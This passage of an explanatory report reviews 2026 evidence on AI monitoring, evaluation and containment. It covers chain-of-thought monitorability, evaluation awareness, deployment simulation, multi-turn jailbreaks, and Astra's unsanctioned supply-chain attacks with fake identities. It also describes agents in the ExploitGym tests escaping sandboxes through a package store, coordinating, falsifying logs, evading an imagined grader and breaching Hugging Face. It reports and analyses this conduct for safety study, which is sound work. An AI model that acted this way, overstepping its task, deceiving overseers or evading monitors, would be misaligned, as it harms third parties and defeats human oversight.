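For this reason, OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong training pressure directly to chains of thought. It can still use what a monitor finds, for example to identify and fix a programming exercise that rewards cheating. This gives up some convenient training data to keep the monitor's evidence reliable.

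The policy is hard to follow perfectly. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and it gave staff at Redwood Research an early draft of its investigation. *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, written in response, welcomed the disclosure but raised the concern that companies might not develop ways to catch such mistakes before they affected several leading models. OpenAI kept its policy and said it was improving its internal checks.

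A model's written reasoning can also become less informative even if developers don't grade it during training. A length limit encourages the model to write less, and larger models can do more of their thinking internally before they produce each word. In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had not made the models noticeably harder to monitor in two large training runs, but it warned that much more training might.

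### Astra is harder to monitor

Less than nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. The company compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, giving the monitor different parts of the record.

| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Harder to monitor at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more |
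| Actions and answers only | Easier to monitor |
| Chain of thought, actions and answers | Harder to monitor at most lengths |

The last row matters most because OpenAI's production monitor reads the full record. The improvement in the middle row is partly misleading. Astra explained its decisions more clearly in some answers, but in other tests it scored better only because the monitor had made mistakes about Sol.

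OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that leaves out useful evidence, and Astra sometimes wrote no reasoning at all. Astra's reasoning was also misleading on some health questions, where information added to the prompt changed its answers but the reasoning made them look independent of that information.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems and did not let them reason in text. Astra solved problems half the time when they would take people an estimated 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The results show that Astra needs its chain of thought less, but they don't measure how much a monitor would miss, because the institute didn't test monitors directly.

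The institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found that it was more compressed and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. In some long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that outsiders depend on were missing.

OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and could sometimes avoid detection when instructed to do so.

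OpenAI released Astra anyway because it performed better than Sol in tests of whether models respect restrictions. Its *Safety overview* (2026) treats the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. The company says it won't accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior extends to new situations. It planned to explain this approach later.

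Some outside experts were more worried about what might follow Astra. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, which can process information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word, so more of a model's thinking can happen outside the text. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain why Astra controls its reasoning better. The experts feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

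### What the monitors have caught

IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of trajectories over five months of real use. The monitor gave none of them the highest severity rating and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories. Many of these alerts came from deliberate attacks by OpenAI's own testers.

An alert rate doesn't show how many failures the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every case that employees had independently reported, which is encouraging, but one reader of the March post pointed out that this is a low bar. A monitor is most valuable when it catches cases that employees don't notice.

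Researchers can measure how many failures a monitor catches by planting the failures themselves. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted server that was outside its assigned task. A monitor with access to the full record caught every successful attack. In another test, researchers told models to do badly on purpose. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor caught fewer than half of the cases in which Astra did badly on coding tasks, and almost none on multiple-choice questions, even when the instructions did not mention monitoring. A deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake, without the trail of suspicious actions that an attack leaves.

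As with misuse filters, false alarms can far outnumber real failures, and here staff have to respond to them. A hypothetical monitor that catches 99% of bad cases and clears 99% of harmless ones has an excellent g-mean² score of 0.98. But if 34 of 54,218 tasks involved serious misbehavior, it would raise about 540 false alarms, or 16 for every real one. Using several stages helps because later investigators can dismiss many alarms before anyone is paged. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and every alarm at that level has been false outside artificial tests.

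OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Each model redid the last turn of each task, with software imitating the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra's included using a secret key without permission and changing a safeguard so that it could install unreviewed code.

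OpenAI judged these cases by reading the models' chains of thought, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the monitor recognised 90% of Sol's serious misconduct but only 45% of Astra's, it would flag Astra half as often even if both models misbehaved equally often. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in simulated workplaces Astra caused harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. Astra probably behaves better in such situations, but a falling number of flags will be weaker evidence of good behaviour if later models are even harder to read.

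### Has interpretability become a safety mechanism?

Researchers could rely less on a model's written reasoning if they could understand its internal activity. Interpretability research, the largest topic in Silva's count of safety papers, aims to provide that understanding. For years, the field's most ambitious researchers have tried to reverse-engineer models, or explain step by step how a model's internal numbers produce its behavior.

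Sparse autoencoders became a popular tool for this work. A single internal number can play a part in many unrelated ideas, so researchers train a second network to rewrite the whole list of numbers, a, as a combination of simpler patterns:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a pattern that the network learns, each *f* is the strength of that pattern at a given moment, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards the network for reconstructing *a* accurately and penalises it for using many patterns at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each pattern and try to name it, for example "flattery" or "computer code".

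In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than detectors built on the patterns sparse autoencoders find, especially when the requests were unlike those in the training data. An autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations imperfectly, and what it leaves out may include information that a detector needs. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it still thought they might help researchers explore a model.

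Other researchers have also turned to simpler tools. *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) describes using probes and steering on specific safety problems without first fully explaining the model. Steering means strengthening or weakening a pattern inside a model to see how its behavior changes. The review estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers take this approach.

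Probes are the clearest example of interpretability in everyday use. The activation classifiers in OpenAI's monitor can lead staff to stop a training run, and Anthropic's misuse filter uses a probe to reduce its computing costs. Neither requires anyone to understand the model as a whole. But developers have to train a probe on examples of what it should find, so it is less useful against failures nobody has imagined. OpenAI trains its misuse classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

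Developers also use interpretability in audits before release. In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic weakened the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehavior increased. This gave Anthropic a reason to trust good scores from ordinary audits less. It later used the same method on Claude Opus 4.6. This use of interpretability affects how people judge a model but doesn't stop the model from doing harm.

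Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem without knowing what to look for. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known flaws in the reward models that score answers, and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth had neither and failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone. The researchers had also planted the objective, and one that developed during ordinary training might be harder to find.

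Researchers cannot yet fully explain how large models work. A more immediate question is whether a model's internal activity can reveal what a shorter chain of thought leaves out. OpenAI is studying activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought, and researchers could use its monitorability tests to score both methods on the same cases.

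## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Many of the best results come from staged tests. Anthropic's retraining eliminated blackmail in a scenario that its own researchers wrote. OpenAI's training against scheming cut covert actions about thirtyfold in artificial tasks, but it only slightly more than halved deception in conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. A model may behave differently in use because it recognised the test, because users ask for things the testers didn't think of, or because the product has filters that the testers switched off. Depending on the difference, a model can look safer or more dangerous in tests than it is in use.

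### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters only if the model behaves differently as a result, which training can encourage. In reinforcement learning, a model that works out what the grader rewards has an advantage over one that simply does the task.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examine this kind of reasoning in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. A more capable model might use the same ability to fake good behavior during training or to evade oversight inside the company that built it.

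Such reasoning is much more common in tests than in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured it in three ways for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real ChatGPT conversations | Staged tests of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model reads the record and calls it a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
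| The model's reasoning discusses how people oversee or score it | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

The first row shows what the model can recognise when asked directly. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations the model mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

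The other two rows show what the model wrote while working. They probably underestimate how often it recognised a test, because a model can do so without mentioning it, and some newer models write less of their reasoning than GPT-5.2 did. Even so, a model that discusses its overseers in most alignment tests but almost never in real conversations is clearly not in the same situation in both.

### Estimating the effect from inside the model

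Even if a model often recognises that it is being tested, that doesn't show how much misconduct this awareness hides. Researchers could compare the runs in which the model mentions the test with those in which it doesn't, but the most contrived scenarios may also be the most likely to elicit misconduct, so the two groups would differ in more than awareness. A better experiment would keep the scenario the same and change the model's awareness that it is being tested.

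Researchers can try to do this through the model's activations, the internal numbers that probes also read. One common method has four steps:

1. Show the model texts that look like tests and similar texts that look like real use, and record its activations for both.
2. Subtract the average activations for real use from the average for tests. The result, v, is a pattern associated with recognising a test.
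3. Run the alignment test again while weakening that pattern at each step, so that the activations a become a − c × v. The researchers choose c, which sets how strongly they weaken it.
4. Compare the misconduct rate with the rate in the unaltered model, and with the rate after a random change of the same size.

Researchers need the random change as a comparison because any disturbance to a model's activations might make it behave worse. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs normally, 2% after a random change and 6% after researchers weaken the test pattern, its awareness of being tested was probably suppressing misconduct in about 4% of runs.

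The estimate depends on how accurately v captures the model's awareness of being tested. If the test texts contain more wrongdoing than the ordinary ones, v may partly represent the presence of wrongdoing. Weakening it would then make the model less alert to wrongdoing, and researchers would wrongly attribute the resulting misconduct to reduced test awareness. They could also underestimate the effect of awareness, since the model may recognise the test through a pattern they didn't find.

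Suppressing models' awareness of being tested increased some kinds of misconduct in Anthropic's audits, but Jan Leike thinks this awareness explains little of the improvement in the company's models. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that the company found and removed a dataset in Claude Opus 4.5's training that caused a lot of this awareness. The finished model was much less aware of tests and also much less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of misconduct, one would expect to see more misconduct once awareness fell.

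This is reassuring, though Leike gives no figures, and the finished model may have differed from the earlier version in other ways. Better safety training could have prevented more misconduct than the loss of awareness exposed. Comparing two models trained identically except for that one dataset would settle the question. Leike also says he can't speak for other companies' models.

### Forecasts from real conversations

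Developers can avoid many of the cues that reveal a test by taking their test material from real users. OpenAI now does this with a method it calls deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in service, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
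4. Grade the replies for known kinds of misbehavior. If 25 replies in 100,000 are hateful, the forecast for hateful replies is 25 per 100,000.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same percentage as for real conversations.

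The fifth step makes the method unusual because anyone with the data can see how wrong the forecast was. Williams and colleagues graded about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The table gives some of their results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
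|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist content | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The simulation correctly predicted that hateful and extremist content would become more common, but it underestimated both increases. Its prediction for violent wrongdoing was almost exact. It missed most of the emotional reliance, and its prediction for harassment was less accurate than assuming no change.

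Across several releases, the simulation was good at predicting whether forbidden content would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual challenging prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the challenging prompts seven times, which is about what chance would produce. OpenAI had been using those prompts in its launch decisions, so this is also a poor result for an established kind of safety test.

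The simulation predicted exact rates less well. Its median error was a factor of 1.5. In OpenAI's example, this means forecasting either 15 or 6.67 in 100,000 when the true rate is 10. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It did better on eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates those will be.

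The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own past conversations. The rates still differed from those in real use, so the main problem was that the simulation ran the model differently from how the product runs it. They estimate that without this mismatch the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

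OpenAI registered its first forecasts in March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. After the release, but before looking at the results, the researchers improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison. The forecasts made before release did not beat either the challenging prompts or the assumption of no change by a statistically significant margin. Williams and colleagues report all of this openly. The published accuracy is therefore partly that of a method they improved after release.

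### What the forecasts leave out

The same AI grader judged the simulated replies and the real ones. If it misses some kind of deception, it will miss it in both sets, and the forecast will look accurate. The grader also relies on the model's chain of thought to recognise several kinds of misalignment, so it may miss more as models write out less of their reasoning.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, which could still mean many cases a day for a popular service. The sample also excluded business customers, software that connects to the model directly, OpenAI's coding product and any conversation with an attached file. Conversations with an old model also can't include requests that people will make only when a new one can fulfil them.

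Very few published studies compare forecast rates with the rates later seen in deployment. The two discussed here, one by Williams and colleagues and one by some of the same researchers, come from one company and test forecasts only for that company's models. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a 2026 position paper, notes that companies already measure their products in use, but mostly through figures such as clicks, speed and customer retention. Those figures show whether a product meets the company's goals, but they can't confirm a claim about alignment that rests on a benchmark.

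Outsiders can't easily fill the gap because they don't have the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a substitute, WildChat, a set of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. Forecasts from it were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, surprisingly good for such old data. But for six kinds of misbehavior linked to agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat is mostly short chats, so it contains little of the work that agents now do.

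Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging each model's replies to 10,000 of the prompts. For the 11 models that also appear in Leike's chart of Anthropic's automated audits, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973. This could mean that everyday conversations reveal the same tendencies as elaborate scenes of sabotage and deception. Sheahan and Carroll also take seriously the possibility that the audit scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals. Leike's evidence of rapid progress would then apply less to the dangerous behavior that the audits were meant to find. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

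### Simulating an agent's work

Testing agents realistically requires more than a realistic conversation, because one task may involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files or websites that have since changed. A developer could connect the unreleased model to live systems, but the model might then do the damage that the test was supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools instead. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some online services. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

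This experiment used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff. When GPT-5.4 repeated its earlier tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at roughly the original rates. So the simulation can reproduce a known agent's past behaviour, but predicting a new agent's behaviour is harder. The calculator-hacking forecast shows how inaccurate a simulation can be when its tools differ from the product's.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

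On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on the weaknesses of common safety tests, Business Standard reports. Many tests send a model a single harmful request and record whether it refuses. Anthropic argues that neither the single request nor the refusal rate reveals enough about how the model behaves in real situations.

A model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well on a test of refusals, but it would also turn away a person in distress who needed sympathy and directions to human help. So Anthropic wants testers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and to ask specialists such as psychologists what a good reply would be.

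Anthropic's example of a harmful conversation is a romance scam in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could be innocent, and only the whole exchange suggests that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit. Anthropic recommends having an AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

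That rule gives higher failure rates partly because each message is another chance to fail. If a model fails on 1% of messages, and its failures are independent, it will fail at least once in about 10% of ten-message conversations. Persistent users can succeed more often than that by learning from each refusal. Cisco, which sells security products, found that some models with good scores on single prompts were much easier to manipulate over several turns. Results also varied with a model's settings. Attacks over several turns succeeded 88.3% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on, so a score for one setting does not reliably predict the score for the other.

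Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their early experiments when they simulated several turns instead of one. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI's sample already contains the earlier part of each conversation, and OpenAI aims to predict averages over ordinary users, few of whom try at length to get past a refusal. Anthropic's recommended method is better suited to finding out what persistent users can achieve. But a model might also recognise the simulated user as artificial, and an AI judge has to grade the longer transcripts. Anthropic warns that such judges may pass a reply containing harmful information because it also includes a disclaimer.

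### Testing without the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much results depend on what testers leave out. Before the model's release, the institute gave it cybersecurity challenges inside a simulated internet. The model could make progress through a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people's systems rely on. That software belonged to somebody else, and attacking it was outside the task.

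Astra carried out such an attack from start to finish in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

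The institute ran the simulation without OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers. According to its paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), they would probably have blocked much of this behavior. The 29.2% therefore measures the model without them, in one difficult situation. Nobody has published the rate with the classifiers running, but if they stopped 95% of these attacks, about 1.5% of such runs would still succeed. The figure would be higher if the successful attacks were the subtle ones that classifiers tend to miss.

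A test without safeguards is still realistic for some uses. Anthropic's models had no customer filters when they broke into real systems during tests, and developers may give trusted security workers less restricted versions. In such cases, the rate measured without filters is closer to the rate in actual use.

OpenAI says that Astra is stronger than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and Astra misbehaved less than Sol in OpenAI's tests. In the institute's tests, however, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. These results can both be right, because OpenAI used past coding tasks and simulated workplaces, where breaking into a stranger's software is seldom useful, while the institute chose a situation where it was useful. A user who read only one set of results would be wrong about which model behaves better in the other kind of work.

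Skill may explain part of the difference too. The institute also ran simulations of this kind on a range of models after Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out an unsanctioned attack during one of its tests in July. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the models that stopped short of attacking mainly said either that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, or that there were practical obstacles. A model that stops because the attack is too difficult may go ahead once it becomes more capable, so a low rate of completed attacks is weak evidence of good intentions.

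Most of the models in that study sometimes attacked. Mythos 5, the model that had misbehaved in reality, did so most often. That is some evidence that the simulation captures a real tendency, although the institute built it with the incident in mind. The institute considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The main limitation it names is that Astra may have detected signs that the environment was artificial. The auditor model that ran the simulation could go back and correct mistakes that revealed this, but only if somebody noticed them. A model that treats the environment as unreal might attack more freely than it would elsewhere, or it might behave better because it detects a possible test.

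### When tests exaggerate the danger

The institute's hardest test of hacking ability, the simulated company network that two versions of Astra broke into, was easier than a real company's network in several ways. It had no human defenders, and some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they worked badly in the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

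Other features of the test could have made the models look weaker than they are. The institute notes that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human helper might all have improved the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and a determined attacker could afford far more. Taken together, these errors leave it unclear whether the test overstated or understated the danger.

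The best evidence that tests can exaggerate danger comes from biology. Language models do well on written questions about laboratory work, which suggests that they could help an untrained person do it. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of those who had AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without them.

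The uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend is 0.052 / 0.066 here, or about 0.8, where 1 means that AI made no difference. But only about four people in the AI group and five in the other group finished, so one more success would have changed the ratio considerably. A trial of this size would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety, but it would probably have missed a doubling. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate laboratory tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

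The trial is therefore strong evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence against a modest benefit. It can't show what later models would do, or how much they would help someone with some training. Like other uplift studies, it also had to use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

Trials like this take months, while companies release new models every few weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then estimating each new model's uplift from its scores. They would save human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. The biology result shows why the spot checks would have to be frequent. Novices with AI did much less well than the models' written scores in mid-2025 would have led people to expect.

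## When test environments failed to contain models

Sandboxes are safety mechanisms as well as places for testing. In 2026, models got past the limits of test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

The largest failure began with ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to turn it into a working attack. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text.

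### What the safeguards were for

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Agents still had to install ordinary software, so OpenAI gave them an internal package store that fetched it. The table below is based on OpenAI's later technical report on what went wrong in July.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sandboxes | Keep each agent away from other agents and from the machine running it | About 1,200 agents communicated, and some took control of the machines around their sandboxes |
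| Package store | Supply software without giving agents internet access | Agents used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet |
| Outbound network controls | Block unauthorised connections | They blocked one agent's direct attempt, but it got out through the package store |
| Security alerts | Warn staff about suspicious activity | Staff received warnings before the attack but let the tests continue or restart |
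| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Find signs of misconduct in agents' reasoning | OpenAI's present system was not yet running on these tests |
| Product filters and instructions | Block dangerous work and keep agents within their task | OpenAI left them out to measure the models' full abilities |

An agent that could misuse the package store could get around each of the first three safeguards, even though they look like separate layers. The last two safeguards were not in place.

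### Two months of warnings

Agents had been misusing the package store since the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

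On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alarm the next day, and the staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym and found the improvised message board. They advised that the test could continue.

A week later the agents overloaded the store and it stopped working. Staff then discovered that agents had taken it over. OpenAI shut it down, built a replacement, closed the flaw the agents had used and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not realise that agents were communicating with each other, although staff had seen the message board ten days earlier. On 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route.

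The alarm of 27 June gave OpenAI enough information to stop the test two weeks before the attack. The company's technical defences were weak, and the people on call had no rule requiring them to treat such a discovery as an emergency. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

When testing restarted, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used the agents' messages and chains of thought to reconstruct what some of them did (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is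 publicly available.

Many of these agents had an impossible task, because the weakness they had to use gave them no way to reach the hidden text. OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave messages in the new package store, and shared what they learned. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

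Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its hidden text, which gave them the answer to every task. But they believed an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating, so hundreds of them spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI had not set one up, and the agents could have scored perfectly by handing in the answers.

The agents attacked Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. Wijk and colleagues sampled 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and classed about 60% as mainly interested in the grader and 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. They did not have time to check the classification closely.

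On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 servers and took private data and four private code repositories.

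The agents' reasoning shows that they often knew this was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

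### Who noticed

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. It had cut off the last intruders on 13 July. Most of the others had stopped running the day before, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

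On 19 July, agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems set off its next alarm. The staff who investigated found stolen Hugging Face credentials and, on 20 July, linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the claim comes from applying a newer system to a failure OpenAI already knew about, and an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

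Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how training had produced the behavior, so the evidence on both comes from OpenAI. The investigators also needed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the records, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

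The two accounts seem to conflict on whether agents succeeded in altering their logs. Some agents learned to falsify the recorded results of their own commands, mainly to deceive the grader they imagined. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in at least 96 records, all of them apparently small experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. If agents can alter those logs, a monitor that reads them could miss an attack however well it interprets the text.

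### Failures at Anthropic and the UK institute

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long-running persistence and messages between agents. Other test environments failed in different circumstances. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were misconfigured and connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out, although Infosecurity Magazine described the incident as an escape.

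The UK institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cybersecurity testing, spread across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The institute has no AI product to sell, so commercial pressure cannot fully explain why testers lose control of agents.

These failures need different remedies. Anthropic could have prevented its incidents by checking that its tests were really offline. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline, but they found a way to connect. In both cases, the testers assumed a boundary would hold and gave models that were very good at hacking a reason to cross it.

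### How training and teamwork contributed

After the attack, OpenAI searched its training records and found that it had rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but had no tool for setting the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. During one training run, agents became increasingly likely to explore systems outside their task. Unauthorised communication did not become much more common overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

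The research model had also trained during the weeks when the package store offered both a message board and a route to the internet. A leaking sandbox can therefore do lasting damage during training, because a model that benefits from one leak may learn to look for another. It is unclear how much this contributed, but researchers could find out by training similar models with and without the faulty exercises. METR has said this experiment would help future investigations.

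Testing one agent at a time would have missed much of the danger. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so the others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability could not have, but they ran no experiment to confirm it.

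The agents also seem to have influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, most of them quickly. An agent that would never have attacked a company on its own may do so when hundreds of others have started. Developers who want to know how such agents will behave have to test them in groups, including groups that someone has deliberately steered toward misbehavior.

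None of this shows how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use, because OpenAI had chosen hard hacking tasks, allowed some agents to reason for far longer than its products do, and removed the usual protections. When it later added the software and instructions from its products, models became more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also tried a tool in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

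Those results are preliminary, and OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a company runs so many agents. If it applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and a single agent had been enough to start the message board.

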